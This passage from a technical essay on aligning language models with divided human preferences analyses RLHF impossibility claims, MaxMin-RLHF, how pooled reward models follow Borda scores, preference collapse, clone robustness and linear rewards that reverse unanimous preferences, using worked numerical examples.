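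The corrected minimum is quite good when the penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak it is as bad as the published one, because c is tiny. At β = 0.1, group 2's best policy answers A with a probability of about two in a billion, and both formulas multiply everything by that probability.

This is far worse in real language models. If a prompt has a billion possible responses, the least likely one can't have a probability above one in a billion. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), there are around 10⁴⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) notes that the number of completions often makes it infeasible to compute Z(x) exactly.

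A large number of responses would not by itself make the bound useless, since λ can grow with that number and offset a small c. But λ fully offsets c only if the model gives all responses similar probabilities, which language models do not. Suppose the least likely token at each position has a probability of one in 100 million, and the average token one in 50,000. After 100 tokens, the rarest string is about 10³³⁰ times less likely than the average string, and the guaranteed loss shrinks accordingly.

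None of this changes the true gap much. Suppose the reference policy in the two-group example produces nonsense once in a million answers, spread evenly over a billion different strings that each have a feature value of 0. At β = 1, group 2's gap is still 1.00, because the KL divergence weights each response by how often the shared model produces it. But the published minimum falls from 0.0023 to about 10⁻¹⁷.

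A better way to measure how much a particular group loses is to estimate the divergence directly. This requires training a second model on only that group's comparisons. The loss is then estimated by sampling answers from the shared model, averaging how much higher their log-probability is under the shared model than under the group's, and multiplying by β. The estimate's accuracy depends on the second model, and a small group may not have supplied enough comparisons to train one well.

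## Is the obstacle the single reward or the single policy?

By the exact formula, a group's loss depends only on β and on how far the shared policy is from the group's own best policy. If two groups have different best policies, one model can't match both, so at least one group loses, whether the developers trained the model on one reward, several or none. Chakraborty and colleagues nonetheless present their theorem as a limit on training with a single reward.

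The same formula gives the size of the unavoidable loss. For two groups and a single prompt, the average of their gaps is smallest when the shared policy is proportional to the geometric mean of their best policies, and that smallest average is

−β · log Σ √(π_1*(y) · π_2*(y))

where the sum runs over responses. The larger of two gaps can't be below their average, so at least one group must lose this much. In the two-group example, where the reward gaps are +2 and −2, the minimum is 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. A better reward model wouldn't lower it. Only giving the two groups different answers would, for instance through personalised models.

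### One reward can produce any policy

Restricting developers to a single reward rules out almost nothing. Take any policy π that gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce, and define the reward

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives back π, so RLHF with perfect optimisation would produce exactly that policy. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, call this reward the induced reward of π. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula. It searches for the policy whose induced reward best explains the comparisons, without training a separate reward model.

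Suppose a developer decides that the fairest compromise in the two-group example is to answer A 60% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, a reward gap of 0.41 in favour of A produces that policy, and at β = 0.1 a gap of 0.041 does. One number per response can encode this compromise or any other. The hard part is choosing a compromise and finding its reward, and fitting one reward model to pooled comparisons settles both by default.

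### The MaxMin policy maximises a single reward too

MaxMin-RLHF, the remedy that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, learns a separate reward r_u for each group and then trains one policy to

maximise [min over u of E[r_u(x, y)]] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The max-min objective comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off fare. The policy it produces is also the optimal policy for a single reward, even though the objective seems to depart from single-reward training.

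To see why, we can replace the minimum over groups with a minimum over weights. Let λ_u be the weight on group u, where the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A weighted average of the groups' expected rewards can't be lower than the smallest of them, and it equals the smallest when the worst-off group has all the weight, so the two minimums are equal. The objective is now linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so the minimax theorem lets us swap the maximum and the minimum. For fixed weights, the problem is ordinary RLHF with the reward Σ λ_u · r_u, and its solution is proportional to π_ref · exp(Σ λ_u · r_u / β). The last step is to choose the weights that minimise the value of that solution, β · E[log Z_λ(x)], where Z_λ is the normalising constant.

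General versions of this result already exist. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) and *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) both prove that the policy with the best worst-case value is also optimal for one particular worst-case reward, the latter using a 1953 minimax theorem by Fan. Both papers are about protecting a model against errors in its reward, not about groups of annotators, but the same argument applies to the groups' weighted rewards. *Projection Optimization* (2025) obtains the MaxMin value differently, as the extreme case of a family of rules for combining several rewards.

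MaxMin-RLHF does need several reward models, because the right weights depend on what each group wants. Once the weights are known, one reward and one ordinary training run are enough. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, turn this into a practical procedure for a related problem, making a model more helpful while meeting safety constraints. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, compute the best weights from the scores, and then train the language model once.

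Huang and colleagues add a short appendix on MaxMin-RLHF, and it contains a mistake. They state that all the weight falls on a single group, so that developers could find the least favourable of the groups' reward models and train on that one alone. A case with two answers shows otherwise. Let group 1's rewards be +1 for A and −1 for B, let group 2's be −1 and +1, and let the reference policy be uniform. If group 1 has weight λ, the combined reward is 2λ − 1 for A and 1 − 2λ for B, and the quantity to minimise is

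β · log cosh((2λ − 1) / β)

The hyperbolic cosine is smallest at zero, so each group gets a weight of ½. The combined reward is then zero for both answers, and the MaxMin policy answers A half the time. Under the appendix's procedure, the two groups would tie and the policy would be trained on one of them. If that were group 1, the value to group 2 at β = 1 would be −1.09, compared with 0 under the equal split.

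A theorem in the same paper states that the function to be minimised is convex, and a convex function can have its lowest point between the ends of its range. The weight does fall on one group if the policy is held fixed, which may be how the error arose. It also does if one group would still be the worst off under its own ideal policy.

The objective averages over prompts, so the same weights apply to all of them, and the groups can lose less by sharing a model than the single-prompt example suggests. Suppose two prompts are equally common, and the gaps for groups 1 and 2 are +4 and −1 on the first prompt and +1 and −4 on the second. Equal weights give combined gaps of +1.5 and −1.5, so with a weak penalty the model follows group 1 on the first prompt and group 2 on the second. Each group loses about 0.5 on average, compared with 1.25 if the model chose at random on both prompts.

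### Which benchmark should a shared model meet?

When groups disagree, no shared model can match each group's own ideal, which is the standard in Theorem 1, so that standard can't help a developer choose between shared models. A developer could instead compare them by how well they serve people on average or how well they serve the worst-off group. For the two-group example at β = 1, the candidates compare as follows.

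| Reward used for training | Share of A answers | Group 1's loss | Group 2's loss | Average loss, weighted 80:20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1's own | 0.881 | 0 | 1.52 | 0.305 |
| Average of the groups' rewards | 0.769 | 0.049 | 1.12 | 0.264 |
| Pooled reward model | 0.728 | 0.085 | 1.00 | 0.268 |
| MaxMin reward | 0.500 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.434 |

By the theorem's measure, MaxMin-RLHF also fails, since both groups have a positive gap. It lowers group 2's loss from 1.00 to 0.43 but makes group 1's five times as large. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the developer cares about the average or the minimum. The pooled reward model is not the best of the four on any of these measures, though it is a very close second on the average.

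If the aim is average welfare, a single reward is exactly the right tool. The average of the groups' objectives, weighted by the size of each group, is

E[Σ η(u) · r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

which is the standard RLHF objective with the mean of the groups' rewards as its reward. Here η(u) has to be group u's share of the people the model serves and not of the comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues go further and argue that the mean is close to the only sensible target. They note that comparisons leave one constant undetermined for each group and prompt, and conclude that only affine combinations of the groups' rewards (weighted sums plus a constant) give the same answer whatever the undetermined constants are. Weighting every person equally then gives the mean.

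Shirali and colleagues' formal proposition requires only that the constants leave the order of the responses unchanged. This is slightly too weak for that conclusion, because the exponential of the summed rewards keeps the same order and isn't affine. But a KL-penalised policy depends on the size of the differences in reward as well as on the order. The informal version of the proposition requires the optimal policy to stay the same, so those differences must stay the same too, and the conclusion follows.

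This is a problem for MaxMin. In the example with rewards of ±1, adding 1 to both of group 2's rewards would not change how either group answers any comparison. But at β = 1 the MaxMin policy now answers A 75% of the time instead of 50%, because group 2 looks better off than before. Adding 2 instead puts all the weight on group 1, and the policy gives group 1's favourite answer, A, 88% of the time. The MaxMin policy still maximises a weighted sum of rewards, but the weights depend on constants that comparisons cannot reveal. Developers have to fix these constants by convention, for example by giving each group an average reward of zero under the reference model.

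An egalitarian can also avoid the problem by minimising the largest alignment gap. Adding a constant to a group's reward raises the value of its best policy and of the shared policy equally, so the gap stays the same. This objective compares what the groups lose rather than how well off they are, and in the two-group example it also leads to the equal split. Shirali and colleagues' argument is therefore an objection to comparing the groups' levels of reward, but not to concern for the worst-off group.

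The mean has a similar weakness, since using it assumes that a reward gap of 2 is worth the same to every group. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation "inherently a social and policy question" and accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

### The pooled reward is not the mean

Defenders of the impossibility argument can accept all of this and still object to single-reward RLHF in practice. One reward would be enough to maximise average welfare, but training on pooled comparisons doesn't produce that reward. In the two-group example this hardly matters, because the pooled gap of 0.99 is close to the mean gap of 1.2, and using it instead of the mean gap lowers average welfare by only 0.004 at β = 1.

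Shirali and colleagues give an example where the difference between the pooled reward and the mean reward is serious. Nine-tenths of users slightly prefer one response, with a gap of 0.5, and the remaining tenth find it offensive, with a gap of 10.5 in the other direction. The mean gap is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.6, so on average the response does harm. But it wins 56% of the comparisons, because each annotator's choice counts as one vote however strong the preference. The fitted gap is therefore +0.24. At β = 0.1 and with a uniform reference policy, the model trained on the pooled reward gives the offensive response 92% of the time. Training on the mean reward would reduce this to 0.2%.

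In another of their examples, three equally common types of user read summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third mildly prefers medium-length ones.

| Type of user | Reward for short | Reward for medium | Reward for long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

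Medium-length summaries clearly have the lowest mean reward, but the pooled reward model ranks them first because they win 50.3% of comparisons against each alternative. In practice, sampling noise could easily reverse such a small margin.

The pooled reward can also change when the responses being compared change, even if nobody's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center opinion surveys and worked out how a pooled reward would rank the answer options. In 306 of the questions, they could change the ranking by changing only how often each option came up for comparison, which doesn't affect the mean reward.

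### What it takes to learn the mean

Collecting more anonymous comparisons won't fix the problem. Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably recover even the ranking by mean reward from such data. In one of their proofs, they multiply every user's rewards by a large number γ and then add indifferent users until the original ones make up only 1/γ of the population. This leaves the mean reward unchanged but makes almost every comparison a coin toss. Populations with different rankings then produce nearly the same data, so an algorithm can't reliably tell which ranking is correct.

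A little information about who answered what helps. If each annotator labels at least two comparisons and the dataset links them, developers can estimate how much the reward gap on a pair varies between users. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO:

p(A over B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · V

where m is the mean gap, V is the variance of the gap, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard DPO uses only the first term. In their simulation with three types of user, the correction moved the trained policy towards the one that is best on average, and making it stronger than the theory prescribes moved it further.

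However, the approximation is meant for moderate disagreement. In the two-group example, where m is 1.2 and V is 2.56, the corrected formula predicts that 64.6% of comparisons favour A. The true figure is 72.8%, and the uncorrected formula is closer, at 76.9%. The correction could therefore make the prediction less accurate when groups are strongly opposed, which is where the mean and the pooled reward can differ most.

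Richer data makes it possible to learn the mean exactly. Suppose one member of every type labels each pair, and we keep only the pairs on which they all agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous vote for A against a unanimous vote for B equal the sum of the types' reward gaps, so dividing by the number of types gives the mean.

This applies to the two-group example if the population is treated as five equally common types, four with a gap of +2 and one with a gap of −2. All five choose A in 7.17% of cases and all five choose B in 0.018%. The log of that ratio is 6, and a fifth of it is 1.2, which is exactly the mean gap. But the method discards the other 93% of the labelled pairs. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods like DPO, which fit a policy directly to the labels, cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss function of this kind that converges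 on the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

Shirali and colleagues tested the unanimity method by fine-tuning Meta's language model Llama-3-8B on a public dataset, replacing its labels with those of three simulated types of annotator who preferred long, medium and short text. A standard reward model agreed with the true mean reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. With DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. The comparison favored the unanimity method because the researchers redrew the three types' labels for each pair until they agreed, so no pair was lost. Real annotators would disagree on some pairs, and those pairs would be lost. The standard reward model's result also shows that pooling can come fairly close to the mean, at least when annotators disagree only about length.

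In practice, they suggest learning a reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, relabeling the comparisons with the average and training one policy on the result. This requires knowing which type each label came from, but the policy still learns from a single reward.

### How optimisation turns a majority into unanimity

How often the policy gives the minority's preferred answer depends on β as well as on the reward. In the two-group example, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 with the same reward model raises the share of A answers from 72.8% to 99.995%.

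Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". In their simplest example, 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% the other. A reward model that captures this split perfectly gives the first response a slightly higher reward, and a policy trained to maximise that reward without any penalty produces the first response every time. They stress that the effect persists even with a perfect reward model, and contrast this with the explanation given by Chakraborty and colleagues, who blame the single reward.

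A KL penalty prevents total collapse but adds its own distortion by pulling the policy towards the reference model, which was not trained on the comparisons. If the reference model in the two-group example answered A 90% of the time instead of half the time, the trained model at β = 1 would answer A 96% of the time, although only 73% of comparisons favour it. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early can't fully remove the bias either, because the optimum that training approaches is biased.

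Their alternative is preference matching. A policy matches a reward if

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all responses y′. With two responses, the model then gives each one exactly as often as the reward model predicts that people would choose it. To find a training objective with this optimum, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown function R(π) to the reward and work out what it must be. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero at the matching policy gives

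R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy of the policy, which measures how spread out its answers are. Preference matching therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with a fixed weight of 1 on the entropy. The ordinary KL objective does the same only if β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform, which is why the two-group example reproduces the 72.8% at β = 1.

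The method performed badly when applied directly to language models. Xiao and colleagues found that the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, rose from about 7 with standard RLHF to 2,344 with preference matching; lower perplexity indicates more natural text. This probably happened because almost all possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and an objective that rewards spreading probability across responses gives some of it to them. A modified version applies the entropy term only to meaningful responses and heavily penalises the rest. It reduced the divergence between the trained model and the matching policy from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. These improvements are sizeable, but they are on a measure of what the method is designed to optimise.

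The method also matches the reward model's preferences, which agree with the population's for two responses but can differ for three. In the summary example, if each user picked a favourite from all three lengths, 22% of the picks would be medium, but preference matching on the pooled reward would produce medium-length summaries 34% of the time. One set of scores can't show that most users feel strongly about length, so matching the population's choices would take more than a change to the optimisation step.

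### Matching shares and maximising welfare

Even a model that matches the comparisons perfectly can serve people worse on average than one that doesn't. In the two-group example with rewards of +1 and −1 and no KL penalty, always answering A gives an average reward of 0.60, while answering A 72.8% of the time, to match the comparisons, gives 0.27. The matched model produces B at random rather than directing it to the people who want it, so group 1 gets B 27% of the time and group 2 still gets A most of the time. Overall, 64% of users receive the answer their group favours, compared with 80% when the model always answers A.

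By the standard of average welfare, then, the near-disappearance of B at β = 0.1 is the correct outcome, and the mean reward also leads to it. Calling it a collapse assumes that a minority's answer should appear in proportion to its support. That assumption is defensible because people use a model many times, and a group that sometimes sees its preferred answer may be better served than one that never does. But this argument concerns fairness or variety over many conversations, which the average reward of individual responses doesn't measure.

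Xiao and colleagues' motivating example uses the model for another purpose, as a substitute for a survey. A restaurant chain asks whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish to its menu, and needs to know whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80, so the model must reproduce the population's shares. A sample of the public's opinions would not help someone who asks for medical advice. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on personal opinion or preference.

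## What does a pooled reward model learn from divided annotators?

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons learns a compromise by default. With three or more responses, that compromise follows the Borda count, a voting rule under which a response can win a pairwise majority vote against every other response and still not rank first.

### The Borda theorem

Take one prompt and a finite set of possible responses. To make a comparison, draw two responses independently from a distribution D over the set and ask a random annotator which is better. The Borda score of a response y is its average chance of winning:

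Borda(y) = E[p(y over z)]

Here p is the pooled preference, the average is over responses z from D, and a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. When D is uniform, leaving out that tie doesn't change the order of the scores, and the examples below leave it out.

**Borda theorem.** Suppose the data are unlimited and the reward model can give each response any reward. If the logistic loss has a finite minimum, the rewards at that minimum rank the responses by Borda score.

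Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. On a single pair, the loss has slope σ(d) − p in the reward gap d. Changing r(y) changes the gap on every pair that contains y, so the slope of the whole loss in r(y) is

D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y over z)]

At the minimum this slope is zero for every response, which means that

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The fitted model therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even if it is wrong about every individual pair. In symbols, Borda(y) = f(r(y)), where f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))]. Because f is strictly increasing and the same for every response, a response with a higher Borda score also has a higher reward.

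The proof doesn't assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, individually or as a pool. It does require the loss to have a minimum, which it lacks if one response wins every comparison, because the loss then keeps falling as that response's reward grows. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by adding a small penalty on squared rewards. The penalty adds another increasing term to f, so the conclusion still holds when every pair comes up equally often.

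The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for average win rates to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957. All of them assumed that the outcomes came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in close to its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2023.

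They also show that a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' own rankings. A response therefore does well if most people place it fairly high, regardless of how strongly they feel. In one of their experiments, the responses are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a response's value to everyone is the number itself. From 0.8 upwards, its value is either twice the number or zero, with equal probability, depending on a hidden variable. The average value rises steadily up to 1, but the Borda score falls from 0.90 just below the threshold to 0.45 just above it. The reward model they trained on comparisons of these responses followed the Borda scores closely.

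### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Annotators compare each pair equally often. A wins a 60% majority against both B and C, so its Borda score is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C every time, so its score is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7. C scores 0.2.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model gives rewards of 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first, about 0.31 ahead of A. The model's predictions for the individual pairs are fairly inaccurate.

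| Comparison | Share of annotators | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Three rewards can't reproduce all three percentages, so the fit spreads the error across them while matching each response's average win rate. B beats C so decisively that its reward rises above A's, even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's. Including C therefore puts B first, even though everyone ranks C below B.

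Policy optimisation then magnifies the gap. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the trained model answers B more than 95% of the time.

A pooled reward doesn't always side with the majority. In this example the minority gets its favourite answer and the majority doesn't, although Chakraborty and colleagues describe single-reward RLHF as ignoring the minority. Their description fits their own premises better than it fits RLHF in general, because their proof assumes that one reward reproduces the pooled preference on every pair, and under that assumption the majority wins every contest. The example breaks the assumption, even if annotators aren't perfectly consistent. Suppose both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward gap of 2 between neighbouring responses in their rankings. A then beats B 54% of the time and C 64% of the time, but its Borda score is 0.59, against 0.67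 for B.

It is debatable whether this is a fault. B is everyone's first or second choice, while A comes last for 40% of annotators, and many people would call B the fairer answer. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. They also mention the classic criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. A developer who wants a compromise might be happy with this result, but should know that it comes from the choice of training loss.

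Annotators can also gain under Borda by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the example, if just over a third of A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop below 0.6 and A would come first. Contractors paid to label responses have little reason to misreport, but users rating a chatbot's answers on a political question might do so.

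### Voting before training

If the developer takes a majority vote on each pair and trains only on the results, as developers of some prominent systems do, the winner changes even though the annotators' opinions haven't. Halpern and colleagues note that this turns the rule into Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A gets the highest reward. Developers who take the vote to remove noise have therefore also changed the voting rule.

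The switch depends on how many people vote on each pair. With one annotator per pair, the vote changes nothing and B wins. With three, A wins each of its contests 64.8% of the time, because a small panel sometimes contains more supporters of B than of A. The Borda scores of the voted labels are 0.65 for A and 0.68 for B, so B still wins. With five annotators, A wins its contests 68.3% of the time and moves ahead, 0.68 to 0.66. In this example, the number of labels per comparison affects not only cost and data quality but also which answer the language model learns to give.

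Copeland's rule always ranks a response first if a majority prefers it to each other response. Such a response may not exist, since majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Near-copies

The Borda score is an average over the responses in the comparison set, so it also depends on which other responses are in the set. This matters in practice because sampling from a language model often produces several paraphrases of the same answer.

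If we add three near-copies of A to the example, and annotators split evenly between any two versions of A, each version has three even contests and two that it wins by 60 to 40, for a score of 0.54. B loses to all four versions of A and beats C, for a score of 0.52. The fitted reward of each version of A is about 0.07 above B's. Two extra copies would only produce a tie at 0.55, but with three, the outcome changes from B to A because the sampler happened to paraphrase A more often. The survey rankings that Shirali and colleagues changed depended on the comparison set in the same way.

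*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* turns the problem into a formal requirement. Adding a near-duplicate of a response to the set should barely change the rewards of all the existing responses, and the near-duplicate should get nearly the same reward as the original. This is stricter than requiring the same winner, because it constrains the whole reward function. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang prove that standard Bradley-Terry fitting with a penalty on squared rewards doesn't meet the requirement.

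Their remedy is to give each response a weight. Picture the possible responses as points in a space where similar responses lie close together. Draw a point uniformly at random and find the nearest response in the comparison set. The weight w(y) is the probability that this nearest response is y, so responses in a crowded region get small weights. The weighted loss is

−Σ w(y) · w(z) · p(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) · Σ w(y) · r(y)²

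where the first sum runs over ordered pairs of different responses and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose B, C and the four versions of A taken together each cover a third of the space. Each version of A then has a weight of 1/12, and the weighted loss gives exactly the rewards that it gave before the copies appeared, with B ahead.

But the result depends on the sizes of the regions. If B and C covered equal regions and A's was more than three times as large as either, A would come first. The designer chooses the space, the measure of distance and the boundaries, and these choices can determine the outcome, just as the number of paraphrases did before. A region's volume has no obvious connection to how often people need the answers in it or how good those answers are. The guarantee also requires that preferences change only gradually with distance. This is a demanding requirement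 for an embedding (a numerical representation of text), because inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a medical instruction.

Ignoring copies isn't always right either. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* notes that when a dataset isn't representative, more comparisons can be valuable even if the responses in them are similar.

### Overruling a unanimous preference

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have its own reward. A real reward model must score responses that nobody has compared, so it has to compute rewards from shared parameters. Under this restriction, it can lose a property that seems basic.

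If rewards are unrestricted and every annotator ranks all the responses, pooled training never reverses a unanimous preference. If everyone ranks y above z, then anyone who prefers z to some third response also prefers y to it. So y does at least as well as z against every other response and beats z directly, and therefore has the higher Borda score.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that linear rewards don't have this guarantee. As in Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem, the reward in their model is a weighted sum of features, which corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model. Each annotator's preferences also come from a weighted sum of these features.

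A pooled reward model can go wrong with only three responses. Response J has features (2, 1), K has (1, 1) and L has (0, 0). Two-thirds of annotators weight the features by (1, 4) and rank the responses J, K, L. The other third weight them by (−1, 0) and rank them L, K, J. The Bradley-Terry fit gives J, K and L equally spaced rewards of 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which only the weights (0.47, 0) produce. The second feature gets no weight, although most annotators care about it more than the first and nobody dislikes it.

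A fourth response, M, has features (−1, 1). It is worth 3 to the larger group and 1 to the smaller group, while L is worth 0 to both. Everyone prefers M to L, but M's fitted reward is 0.47 lower. With β = 0.1 and equal probability under the reference policy, the trained model would produce M about a hundredth as often as L.

More data would help in this case. If annotators compared M with each of the other responses as often as they compared those with one another, the fitted reward would put M about 1.1 above L. But Ge and colleagues prove that the problem can remain even when every annotator has ranked all the responses in the data. For the logistic loss, and practically any other convex loss a developer might use, they construct a case in which the best linear reward reverses a unanimous preference. In the same cases, that reward also fails to reproduce the majority ranking, although another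 linear reward could reproduce it in full.

The construction places the unanimously preferred response very close to its rival. If M moves to (−0.01, 0.01), for example, everyone still prefers it to L, but the fit to all six pairs gives it a reward 0.001 lower than L's. M and L are then so similar that no moderate weights could separate their rewards by much, and the pair adds about log 2 to the loss whichever has the higher reward. Ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss, so the disputed comparisons determine the weights.

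A reversal of 0.001 would be harmless in practice, because at β = 0.1 the model would produce M only about 1% less often than L. But in a real dataset, comparisons between any two particular responses make up a tiny part of the data. The reversal can then be much larger, because the fit stays close to the one that gave M a deficit of 0.47.

The published proof, which uses near-copies of all three original responses, contains a minor error. It gives the larger group weights of (1, 1), which rank the copy of L below L, but the argument needs the copy to rank above L. Weights of (1, 2/δ), where δ is a small number that sets the position of the copy, produce the right ranking. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, mention an incorrect parameter value in the proof, presumably this one, and agree that the theorem still holds after the correction.

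In this model, some linear reward always respects every unanimous preference, because any one annotator's own reward does. Training can still reverse a unanimous preference because other weights can give a lower loss. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that outputs a linear reward using only which response the majority prefers in each pair must also sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. They propose a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward can put there without reversing any unanimous preference, and picks the one that beats the most other responses by majority vote.

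### Why it happens, and whether bigger models escape

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, the loss penalizes a large reward gap in either direction. If enough pairs are disputed, this penalty keeps all the weights small, much as an explicit cap would. Comparisons that are common, or between responses with very different features, then have the most influence on the weights, while a unanimous pair has little if it is rare or its responses have similar features.

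With an explicit cap on its weights, a reward model can get a preference wrong even without disagreement among annotators. In another example, a single annotator cares mainly about the second feature, but the responses in the data differ mostly in the first. With the length of the weight vector fixed at 1, the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature, and the model reverses one of the annotator's preferences.

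Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible, up to a fixed limit, doesn't solve the problem. For polynomial rewards of degree d, they construct a set of d(d + 1) + 2 responses, with only three annotators and two features, on which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. The set has 8 responses for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They extend the result to neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the size of the parameters.

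The proof fixes the type of reward model first and then builds a dataset on which it fails. If the dataset is fixed first, a flexible enough model can give every response its own reward, and the Borda theorem then rules out reversals. Modern reward models have billions of parameters, and developers often train the features along with the last layer. The theorems therefore show that reversals are possible in restricted models, but not that they are likely in a large one.

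Hollender and Kraiczy also look for conditions that prevent reversals. They prove that linear rewards respect unanimity, under some further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions in the feature space. Even then, a linear reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking. Responses sampled from a language model won't meet the conditions exactly, but a developer could choose or reweight comparisons to come closer.

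The main setting of interest is constitution-style training, where written principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness replace the annotators. Large groups of people rarely agree completely, but unanimity is common in this setting because one response can easily be better than another on all three principles. A reward model that ranked the better response lower would be hard to defend, however one weighs the principles.

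### How often reversals occur

Nasipuri and colleagues measured reversals in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements to help groups find common ground. In each of the 2,710 rounds in the data, five people ranked four statements on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 rounds at a time, represented each of the sample's 2,000 statements by 768 features from a ready-made text-embedding model, and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward.

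| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Their own method also produces a linear reward, but it penalises the reward directly for reversing unanimous and majority preferences. It leaves few reversals, so a linear reward could have matched nearly all of these preferences. Most of the reversals under the Bradley-Terry loss therefore come from what that loss optimises, not from the limits of linear rewards. However, the researchers counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, and with 768 adjustable weights the improvement may not carry over to new statements.

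Both Borda scores and shared parameters can overrule a majority, and the experiment doesn't separate their contributions to the 22.71%. Borda scores can do this even when rewards are unrestricted. But they never reverse a unanimous preference, so if the rankings are complete and the fit is accurate, the 2.24% must come from the shared parameters. Agreement among five people is still weak evidence of agreement in the wider population. If the population splits 60 to 40 on a pair, a random panel of five is unanimous about 9% of the time, so the population may have been divided on some of the reversed preferences.

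## Can any single score reproduce a divided population's comparisons?

A single score can reproduce a population's comparisons in a strict or a loose sense. In the strict sense, which the impossibility proof by Chakraborty and colleagues assumes, the score must predict the percentage of people who prefer each response in every pair. When groups with different preferences are pooled, usually no single score can do this. In the loose sense, the score only has to be higher for whichever response most people prefer. This is impossible only when majorities form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and there is little evidence on how often that happens. Even when such a score exists, a Bradley-Terry fit can produce a different one that ranks some pairs against the majority.

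### Why mixed groups don't fit

The Bradley-Terry model equates the log-odds of preferring one option to another with the difference in their rewards. The reward difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so the log-odds must add in the same way. The log-odds of a mixed population's preferences generally don't add this way.

Suppose half the annotators have rewards of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half are indifferent and choose at random.

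| Comparison | First half | Whole population | Log-odds in the population | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 | 65.2% |
| B over C | 88.1% | 69.0% | 0.80 | 65.2% |
| A over C | 98.2% | 74.1% | 1.05 | 77.9% |

The indifferent half splits evenly on every pair, so no response can win more than 75% of the population's comparisons, however much the other half prefers it. This limits the log-odds to 1.10, but a sum of reward gaps has no limit. If the log-odds added up, the log-odds of A over C would be 1.60, and A would win 83% of the time.

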